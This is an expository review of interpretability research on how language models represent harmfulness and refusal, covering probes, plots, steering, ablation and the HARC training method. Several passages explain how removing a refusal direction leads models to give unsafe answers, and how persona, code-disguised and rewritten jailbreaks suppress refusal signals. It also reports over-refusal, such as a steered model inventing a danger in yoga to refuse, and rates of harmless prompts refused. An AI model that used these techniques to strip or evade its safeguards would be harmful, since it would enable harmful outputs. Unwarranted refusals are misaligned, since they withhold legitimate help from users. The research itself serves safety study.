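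Taken literally, linear separability means that a straight boundary puts every harmful prompt on one side and every harmless prompt on the other. An F1 of 83 does not demonstrate separation by any boundary, straight or curved. The 99.1 comes closer, but Khatri and colleagues used only WildJailbreak's plain prompts, not its adversarial ones, and plain prompts can be easy to tell apart by their vocabulary. On Schwarz's broad data, a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.976.

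A linear probe may be applied after a non-linear step. Schwarz's difference-in-means probe takes the largest value of each entry over the tokens of a request before it applies any weights, so its score is linear in the resulting vector but not in the activations of the individual tokens. Monitors for production use, such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), smooth their scores over successive tokens and can combine several layers. These choices are sensible for a detector, but they make it harder to infer how the model represents harmfulness at a single token and layer.

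Oldfield and colleagues compared linear and non-linear probes on activations averaged over a whole prompt. On WildGuardMix, the linear probe did nearly as well as the non-linear ones, but all of them had F1 scores 11 to 17 points below perfect. In these averaged activations, the dataset's classes are therefore about as readable by a linear probe as by the non-linear probes tested, but they are not linearly separable.

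## Measuring the shape of harmfulness in activation space

A linear probe for harmfulness can score well whether all harmful prompts shift activations in the same direction, each kind of harm has its own direction, or the activations follow a curve as the harm gets more severe. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to plot the activations or compare the directions for different kinds of harm.

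### Plotting activations in two dimensions

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) used plots to argue that refusal is not a linear feature. They ran equal numbers of harmful AdvBench prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts through six small chat models of up to about 3 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's activation after the attention and feed-forward steps in each layer, then used three methods to reduce these activations to a few dimensions.

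Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most and keeps the first few, so a PCA plot is a linear projection of the activations. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear. t-SNE converts the distances between activations into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves the points around on the plane until the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network on the plane.

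Hildebrandt and colleagues scored the results with the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV). This measure rescales each of the D coordinates of the plot to a standard deviation of ½ and then compares distances:

GDV = (mean distance within a class − mean distance between classes) ÷ √D

A GDV of 0 means the classes overlap completely, and −1 means they are very strongly separated. The table gives each method's lowest value at any layer.

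| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.45 | −0.62 | −0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −0.44 | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Bloom-560M | −0.41 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Bloom-3B | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.66 |

Hildebrandt and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes better than PCA in every model, and concluded that refusal is non-linear and multidimensional. At layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5B, the harmful prompts also split into sub-clusters, which they thought might correspond to more specific kinds of harm.

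### Why the plots are weak evidence of non-linearity

At layer 18 of Qwen2-1.5B, UMAP produced two compact clusters with a wide gap between them. A straight line easily separates them, so the plot gives no reason to expect a non-linear probe to do better than a linear one.

Part of the difference in scores comes from the GDV itself. Suppose two equally large, bell-shaped clusters are so far apart that a line separates them perfectly. In a two-dimensional PCA plot, one axis separates the clusters and the other shows only variation within them. The GDV rescales both axes to the same spread, which magnifies the variation within the clusters. The score is then about −0.45, however far apart the clusters are. t-SNE or UMAP may place the same clusters in opposite corners of the plot, where both axes separate them and the GDV approaches −1. The six PCA scores, from −0.40 to −0.51, are therefore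 about what perfect linear separation would produce, although other layouts could produce them too.

t-SNE also makes weak clusters look strong. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that its output stays the same if one adds a constant to every squared distance between points. For example, suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, so the distances themselves are 10.05 and 10.20, and the clusters have almost disappeared. Both datasets have the same possible t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues proved that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters.

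UMAP's sub-clusters need similar caution. The algorithm is partly random, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example of a projection splitting a single class into several groups. Rerunning it is a useful but insufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the plots are extremely stable even though they overfit noise.

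The comparison also takes scores from different layers. For Qwen2-1.5B, the best PCA score came from layer 4, the best t-SNE score from layer 2 and the best UMAP score from layer 18.

### What else differs between the prompts

Hildebrandt and colleagues grouped prompts by dataset rather than by whether the model refused them, so the separation in their plots may reflect any difference between AdvBench and Alpaca, even a trivial one. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that final punctuation alone distinguishes the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed it before measuring. Hildebrandt and colleagues do not mention doing so. In Qwen2-0.5B, PCA separated the prompts best at the first of 24 layers, where the model has done little processing. That would be early for the model to detect harm, but not to detect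 a difference in wording or punctuation.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much such differences matter. They trained probes on several pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When the same harmless content was rephrased in a different form, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of it as harmless. A probe can therefore label a prompt as harmful because of its form, even when its content is harmless.

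Studies disagree about how harmful and harmless prompts are spread in activation space. In Llama-3.2-3B, Hildebrandt and colleagues found that harmful prompts formed a compact cluster while harmless ones were widely spread. Llorente-Saguer had reported the reverse for other small models in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), where the harmful prompts were too diffuse to have a compact centre that carried over to new samples. The models and methods differ, so both results may be right, but neither describes harmfulness in general.

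### One direction for 55 kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harmfulness into 55 kinds, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons, and trained a linear probe for each. They trained each probe on the tokens of 10 harmful prompts of its kind and 10 harmless Alpaca prompts shared by all 55 probes. The main experiments used the output of the attention step in Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out data, the probes averaged 90% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.97.

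To measure how many directions the probes had found, Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values. These measure how far the vectors collectively extend along perpendicular directions, ordered from the greatest extent to the least. The effective rank is the smallest number of these directions that accounts for a chosen share of the "energy", the sum of the squared singular values.

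Suppose the singular values are 10, 2 and 1. Their squares are 100, 4 and 1, which sum to 105. The first direction accounts for 100/105, or 95.2%, of that sum, so the effective rank at 95% is 1. The first two directions account for 99.05%, so the effective rank is 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.5%. Without squaring, the first direction would account for only 77% of the total.

Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 at 95% of the energy in every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 vectors were nearly parallel in those layers. If the vectors had equal lengths and every pair were separated by the same angle, that angle could be at most about 18 degrees. Results for Qwen2-7B were similar, but the rank fell to 1 only at lower shares of the energy.

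The effective rank of the probes differs from the number of dimensions in which the prompts vary. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of human judgements of harm, needed 119 principal components to cover 95% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's activations on its prompts. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the effective-rank formula to a third quantity, the changes that safety training made to Llama 3.1 8B's activations. After training on examples of refusals, the rank was 1 in the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20, where one dominant direction predicted refusal and smaller ones responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

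### How a shared set of safe prompts can lower the rank

The low rank could come from the study's design. All 55 probes separated their harmful prompts from the same ten harmless Alpaca prompts. If the Alpaca prompts differ in style from the harmful dataset, every probe can use that difference.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each probe's vector is the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. The style difference adds 10 units to every vector along one shared direction, and each kind of harm adds 2 units along its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The shared direction then accounts for 96% of the energy, so the effective rank at 95% is 1, even though every kind of harm has its own direction. Now suppose the harmless prompts match the style of each kind of harm, so the 10 units cancel, and harm itself adds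 2 units along a shared direction. The effective rank is now 50, although the kinds of harm are only as distinct as before.

Using only ten prompts per kind of harm would not by itself produce a low rank, because sampling noise differs between kinds and makes the vectors less parallel. But all the probes share the same ten harmless prompts, so they all learn any peculiarities of those prompts, which makes the vectors more parallel.

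Several of Shah and colleagues' other results suggest that the shared direction reflects more than harm. The 55 kinds include tax planning as well as weapons, and equal harmfulness is an unlikely reason for their directions to be nearly the same. When Shah and colleagues grouped the probe vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance. For several probes, they also listed the ten highest-scoring words in a separate collection of text. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 shared nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman".

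The probes also did poorly on unfamiliar data. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 into one detector by taking the highest score, then tested it on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 65% across layers for attention outputs and 60% for the residual stream, compared with 50% for guessing. The test should have been easy for a harmfulness detector, because mathematics problems look nothing like requests for harmful help.

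### Removing a direction and training again

If harmfulness had only one direction, a new linear probe should fail once that direction is removed. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what was left. Its accuracy averaged about 87%, barely below the original 90%. The second probe was also linear, so its success suggests there is at least one more usable direction, rather than supporting Shah and colleagues' interpretation that each kind of harm may have a non-linear representation.

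The second direction may not represent a separate aspect of harm either. A probe's weights usually don't match the difference in means, especially after training on only 20 prompts, so removing the probe's direction leaves part of that difference for a new probe to use.

Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means itself, in four chat models with up to about a billion parameters. When directions were fitted again, their average AUROC fell from above 0.98 to 0.60 when the activations combined all the tokens of a prompt, and to 0.78 when they came from the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. Much of this drop follows from the method, so it is weaker evidence for a single direction than it appears. Removing the difference in means makes the two training averages equal, and logistic regression can then do no better on the training data than give every prompt the same score. That would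 be true even if harmfulness occupied five dimensions. Llorente-Saguer used a different fitting method that is not strictly subject to this limit, but the removal also took away the main signal it relied on. Removing the difference in means can therefore underestimate the number of dimensions harmfulness occupies, while removing a probe's direction can overestimate it.

The direction also depends on which tokens are used to compute it. At the same layer, the direction computed from all tokens was about 73 degrees from the one computed from the last token. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC of a refitted all-token probe by at most 0.02.

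### Testing the directions by steering

Shah and colleagues also tested the direction that their 55 probes shared most. They subtracted it from activations in five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the length of each activation constant. Another model then judged the answers to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The unmodified model gave safe answers to 89. At the best steering strength, all 100 answers were safe, and accuracy fell slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that improves a prompt over many rounds, from 94% to 50%. The same attack succeeded every time on Qwen2-7B, with or without steering.

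Ablation had a much smaller effect. Removing the dominant direction from Llama raised the number of safe answers from 89 to 91 out of 100, and so did removing all 55 directions. Shah and colleagues saw the match as support for a low-rank subspace, but a change of two answers is too small to show whether the two ablations differ in effect.

Matched prompts provide better evidence on whether one direction is enough. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used 11 categories from the same harm classification as Shah and colleagues. For each category, they built 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and sentence forms. In one pair, the harmful prompt asked for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one asked for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They computed a difference in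 means for each category and another for all categories together, then removed the general direction from each category's vector, which left a vector perpendicular to general harm.

They added these remainders to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. In all three models tested, the remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "yes" answers most, while several others had little effect. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. So the general direction doesn't capture everything that makes these models label a request harmful.

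The remainders could still represent topics that a model associates with harm. The example for adult content pairs a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so the difference between them includes sexual content as well as harmfulness. Park and colleagues also found that adding most of the remainders increased the similarity between later layers' activations and the general harm direction more than adding random perpendicular directions did. Later layers may therefore compute harmfulness partly from topic, so two directions that are perpendicular at one layer may not remain independent.

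### Harm categories during training

An untrained model can't have learned what harm is, so it is a useful baseline for these measurements. Maruyama and Pace (2026) examined 39 versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in its training, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. They used seven categories of harm from the BeaverTails dataset, with 1,000 training prompts each, and Alpaca prompts as the harmless class. For each category and version, they computed the difference in means at layer 15.

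Near the start of training, these directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and these vectors are easy to tell apart in thousands of dimensions. A linear probe can therefore classify prompts much as a word count would. The high score shows that the datasets use different words and that the activations preserve those differences, not that the model has a concept of harm.

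Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. In some categories, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum even with random weights, so the rewriting must have left some other clue. They also tested the directions on Wang and colleagues' harmful prompts and harmless versions of them with the same form. On this matched data, the untrained network scored close to chance, and the AUROC mostly rose with training. When the harmless versions had a different form, the early scores were high again.

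The rise on matched data is much better evidence of learning than any single high score. It doesn't show exactly what the model learned, since even matched prompts differ in words such as "bomb" and "bread". A control with random labels had an average AUROC of 0.51 over 20 runs, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but individual runs varied more in later versions of the model, so a single high score could still be luck.

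The seven directions never merged into one. Violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed fairly close together, privacy stayed apart, and hate speech and discrimination were usually in between. This arrangement changed most in the first 100,000 steps and was fairly stable afterwards. Some of it was already present in the random network, so it too must partly reflect wording. Finding several directions is therefore open to the same objection as a high AUROC, unless the arrangement also appears on matched prompts.

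Steering showed a clearer difference between early and late directions. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six versions to the finished chat model. Without steering, that model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusal. Those from about step 100,000 onwards had modest effects, and those from after chat training could raise refusals to nearly 100%. Subtracting a direction reduced refusals only a little. The failure of early directions is partly expected, because the finished model may store the same information along different directions. Steering each version with its own direction would be a fairer test, but it wouldn't work on early versions because they can't yet refuse requests.

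### Telling one direction, several directions and a curve apart

Studies that label prompts only as harmful or harmless cannot find a curve by comparing averages, because two averages always lie on a straight line. Detecting a curve requires at least three levels of harm, or some other measurement of how activations are arranged within each class. The table shows the results that three suitable measurements would give if the prompts matched in topic and form.

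| Measurement | One direction | A few directions | A curved surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the harmful-minus-harmless differences, across kinds of harm | 1 | 2 or more | Usually 2 or more |
| Average activations at increasing levels of severity | One straight line | A straight line for each kind of harm | A line that bends |
| Intrinsic dimension compared with the number of flat dimensions | Equal | Equal | Intrinsic dimension is lower |

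Effective rank can distinguish one direction from several, but it can't distinguish several separate directions from a curve. The circle of weekdays has an effective rank of 2, and so do two unrelated concepts that each have their own direction. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on a shape. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle is enough, even though it spans two dimensions. Another way to detect bending is to compare distances along the surface with straight-line distances, as some steering studies do.

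A few safety studies use measures that allow for curves, but they apply them to other questions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the cloud of tokens within a single prompt at each layer and uses the results to detect malicious prompts. This describes the shape of individual prompts, not how harmful and harmless prompts are arranged relative to each other. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) compares inputs with and without hidden malicious instructions using persistent homology, a method that records which clusters and loops appear as one links points over increasing distances. A loop would be evidence of a curved shape, but one could attribute that shape to harm only if the inputs were otherwise alike.

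The evidence so far favours a shared harmfulness direction plus some directions specific to particular kinds of harm. Park and colleagues' matched pairs support this best, because the other studies take their harmful and harmless prompts from different sources. None of these studies used graded levels of harm to test whether the representation curves. That would require sets of prompts that become more harmful step by step while the topic and wording stay as similar as possible, and human ratings like those in *PluriHarms* to confirm the order. A curve would still need careful interpretation, because concepts with straight directions can add up to one.

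## Adding and removing directions to test what controls refusal

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may play no part in whether a model refuses. To test this, researchers add or remove the direction while the model runs and count refusals. If adding it to the activations of harmless requests makes the model refuse them, that change is sufficient to cause refusal. The direction is not necessary if the model still refuses harmful requests after researchers remove it from their activations.

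Both tests can mislead. Adding a direction too strongly can make the model produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor an answer, so some researchers also check that replies are coherent. Removing a direction might stop refusals by destroying something they depend on, such as the model's recognition that a request is harmful. The counts are averages, so they can hide the fact that the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. A direction that passes both tests may also not be the only one that does.

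### One direction in 13 chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested both adding and removing directions in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each candidate direction was the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, they kept the candidate that best caused refusals when added and prevented them when removed, using a small validation set.

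Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Removing the chosen direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

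Removing the direction also had fairly small effects on other behavior. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. In a separate experiment on one small model, a string of text that stops the model from refusing lowered the activations' component along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. This suggests that the direction also matters for refusal when nobody edits the activations, although the experiment used only one string that stops refusals.

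Calling the direction necessary for refusal overstates the result for some models. With its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), Llama-2-7B still refused many HarmBench requests after the direction was removed. It gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of them, compared with 79.9% without the system prompt. Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without it. The safety guidelines in Llama-2's system prompt did not fully explain the difference between the two models.

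Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The yoga reply fits that interpretation, since the model justified its refusal by inventing a danger.

### Other directions that pass both tests

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions using gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They wanted adding more of a direction to steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. Across seven models, removing the directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than removing the difference in means.

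They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has both properties. A concept cone is the set of all sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other. In two dimensions, it is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked 256 random directions from each cone. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions worked poorly, though this happened more slowly in larger models.

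Removing one direction can still affect another that is perpendicular to it, because later layers build on the edited activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the component along the difference in means also shrank in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition than being perpendicular: two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer considered.

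Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that came close to meeting this condition. Removing any one of them stopped more refusals than removing a random direction, although each new direction usually had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, but combining differences in means from different layers did not help. They concluded that several independent mechanisms control refusal.

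The search could have found directions that change the output but that ordinary text never activates. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by optimising strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions, which showed that text can affect it, but not that ordinary requests do. They also optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

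### Many effective directions, one decision

Several directions can pass both tests even if a single number determines whether the model refuses. Suppose an activation has two entries, with harmful requests at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). A later layer adds the entries, and the model refuses if the sum is above 1.5. The direction along either entry then passes both tests. Setting that entry to 0 for a harmful request lowers the sum to 1, so the model doesn't refuse, and adding 2 to it for a harmless request raises the sum to 2, so the model refuses.

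Adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) to a harmless request raises the sum to 2, so either direction is sufficient for refusal. Removing either entry from a harmful request lowers the sum to 1, so each direction is also necessary. Every direction between them passes both tests too, which makes that quarter of the plane a two-dimensional concept cone. Removing the first entry doesn't change the second, and removing both lowers the sum further than removing one. The example therefore has a cone, separate contributions and a larger effect from combined removal, even though refusal depends on only one sum.

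The threshold determines which directions pass the removal test. If the model refuses whenever the sum is above 0.5, removing either entry alone leaves a sum of 1, so the model still refuses. Removing a direction now stops the refusal only if the direction is within 30 degrees of (1, 1). Adding any direction in the cone still makes the model refuse.

The example also suggests why larger cones work less well. Suppose there are five entries, harmful requests have a 1 in each, and the threshold is again three-quarters of their total. Removing one entry leaves 4, which is above the threshold of 3.75. Removing a direction at the edge of the cone therefore doesn't stop refusal, but removing the diagonal still does. Real models may not work this way, but the example shows that finding a cone doesn't rule out one-dimensional control. Stronger evidence of separate mechanisms would be a direction whose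 removal stops some kinds of refusal but not others.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chatbots also refuse requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each direction was the difference in means between 32 prompts that called for that kind of refusal and 32 harmless ones.

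In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the directions for general safety and incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of 0.13. Directions computed from different samples of the same category usually had cosine similarities of at least 0.96, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities or information.

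The table compares the effects of adding and removing five of these directions in Gemma. The last column gives the share of refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused after the removal.

| Direction | Harmless prompts refused, moderate push | Harmless prompts refused, strong push | Refusals stopped by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 99% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 14.1% |
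| Treating the model as human | 66% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Missing abilities | 69% | 96% | 3.1% |
| Incomplete request | 47% | 88% | 0.0% |

Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one shared control knob, because adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions' effects are most alike under strong steering, when the model refuses nearly every prompt and the effects have little room to differ. Under moderate steering, refusal rates still differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The baseline is also uncertain, because half of the harmless prompts were supposed to be ones that the unsteered model refused, but Llama-3-8B refused only 26% of them in one run without steering. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect.

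By contrast, removing a single-category direction stopped at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama, but up to 74% in Qwen. This resembles the example with the lower threshold, in which many directions can cause a refusal when added but few can prevent one when removed.

Joad and colleagues' main results give much higher figures, between 70% and 87%, for a direction described as mixing all 11 kinds of refusal. But these figures match the appendix results for directions built in other ways, including one from a single dataset. For the mixed directions in the same three models, the appendix gives averages of only 27% to 46%. The evidence that all kinds of refusal share a component is therefore weaker than the main results suggest.

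In another test on Gemma, removing a safety direction left at most 15% of refusals in each safety-related category. Between 34% and 45% of refusals remained for requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Those refusals seem to depend partly on something other than this direction.

Adding different directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for treating the model as human produced refusals that all cited the model's own limits, while the general safety direction produced refusals that all cited safety or ethics. The differences were smaller in Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common reason for most directions.

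To check whether the directions reflected topics instead of kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but call for a different kind of refusal. They then steered Gemma with directions from the rewritten prompts. Steering with one of these directions raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two others had no clear effect, and three from prompts rewritten to call for safety refusals changed only four to seven replies.

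Joad and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions, called latents, to explain why the effects of steering are similar. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 latents that responded most strongly to refused harmful prompts relative to answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 latents appeared on all 11 lists. This shared core includes latents for disinformation and other harmful content. Latents specific to certain kinds of refusal responded to harassment or requests to transcribe audio, for example. Steering with an average of only ten top latents also increased refusals.

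The overlap may exaggerate the size of the core. Few latents are active on any one token, so a list of 1,000 can include many that barely distinguish the two groups. Most of the lists also used the same harmless prompts. The labels are uncertain too, because the language model that wrote them sometimes described the same latent differently on different data. For example, it linked one latent to missing input in the combined data and to malware and doxxing in the crime prompts.

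### How many directions control requires

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions, t, that a subspace needs to control the behaviour reliably. With each extra dimension up to t, adding the subspace and removing it should both work at least as well as before. Beyond t, more dimensions should bring little or no improvement. The paper scores adding a subspace by the share of replies that are coherent refusals, and removing one by the share that are coherent and not refusals.

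Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B on two kinds of refusal. For safety refusals, in which the model refuses a harmful request, they derived subspaces from differences between harmful and harmless prompts. For instructed refusals, in which the model has been told to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion, they compared harmless questions followed by a refusal with the same questions followed by a helpful answer. They used 200 pairs for each kind and three extraction methods to build subspaces with one, two, three and five dimensions.

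Each test setting had 50 prompts, with three sampled replies to each. To test adding, they used harmless questions. To test removal, they used four settings:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

One dimension was enough to control safety refusals in both models. Adding it worked nearly as well as adding a larger subspace, and removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests, whether or not the model was instructed to refuse them. All three extraction methods produced effective directions in Qwen, and all but principal component analysis did in Llama. Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference before looking for directions, so it may discard the difference in means that works.

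Even a five-dimensional subspace did not reliably control instructed refusals. In Llama, the effect of adding a subspace mostly levelled off at three dimensions with one method, but removal failed in all four settings. In Qwen, removal changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Removing the safety subspace did little to stop instructed refusals in either model, so the direction that controls safety refusals does not control refusals in general.

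With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for a result near 50% and 8 points for one near 90%, so the experiment could have missed modest gains from adding dimensions. The failure with five dimensions also applies only to the subspaces that Wang and colleagues extracted. They took activations for instructed refusals after the reply was complete, and a direction that identifies a finished refusal does not necessarily trigger one. A search like Wollschläger and colleagues' might find a better subspace.

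The result for safety refusals is compatible with concept cones. Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions needed to steer the behavior, while a cone's dimension is the number of linearly independent directions that each work alone. In the example with the sum of two entries, the steering dimensionality is one and the cone has two dimensions.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

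These experiments don't show whether the safety direction represents refusal itself or the harmfulness that leads to it. This is hard to tell from ordinary prompts, because chatbots refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

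They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, which includes formatting that the chat system adds after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, with answered harmful requests closer to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones. At the end of the full prompt, they grouped by the model's behaviour, with answered harmful requests closer to answered harmless ones. Refused harmless requests fitted the same pattern.

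Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first token and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To separate the two effects, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

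The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusals, because the model gave an affirmative answer. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" answers the question rather than refusing it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just promote words associated with refusal. If so, it could push the model towards "No" and hide a change in its judgement of harm. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

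Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, reduced the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong, which is further evidence that the two signals can change separately. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8%. The harmfulness signal also remained largely intact after further training had made a model accept harmful requests.

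### Coupling the two directions in training

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, training might strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first compared the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in some later ones.

They then examined successful jailbreaks at a late layer. Prompts that gave the model a persona activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Prompts rewritten by another model suppressed the harmfulness direction and activated the refusal direction, but the model still answered. A strong component along the refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal.

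Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The harmfulness signal returned strongly while the model answered the persona and rewritten prompts, and more weakly while it answered prompts disguised as code. They measured each type of jailbreak at the token where its signal was strongest, so these readings are higher than an average over the reply would be.

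Their training method, HARC, aims to make harmful prompts activate both directions. For each prompt, p(harm) and p(refusal) are the cosines between the activation at the relevant token and the corresponding direction. The loss for a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

where m is the level that both cosines should reach. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any cosine above zero. A similar loss applies to the replies. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

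The table gives average results over four kinds of jailbreak, the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, and the average score on five capability tests. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same training data as HARC.

| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
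| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all three measures in both models. But ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless requests, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions. The loss raises each cosine separately and doesn't directly tie the two directions together, but they were more closely aligned in the targeted layers after training.

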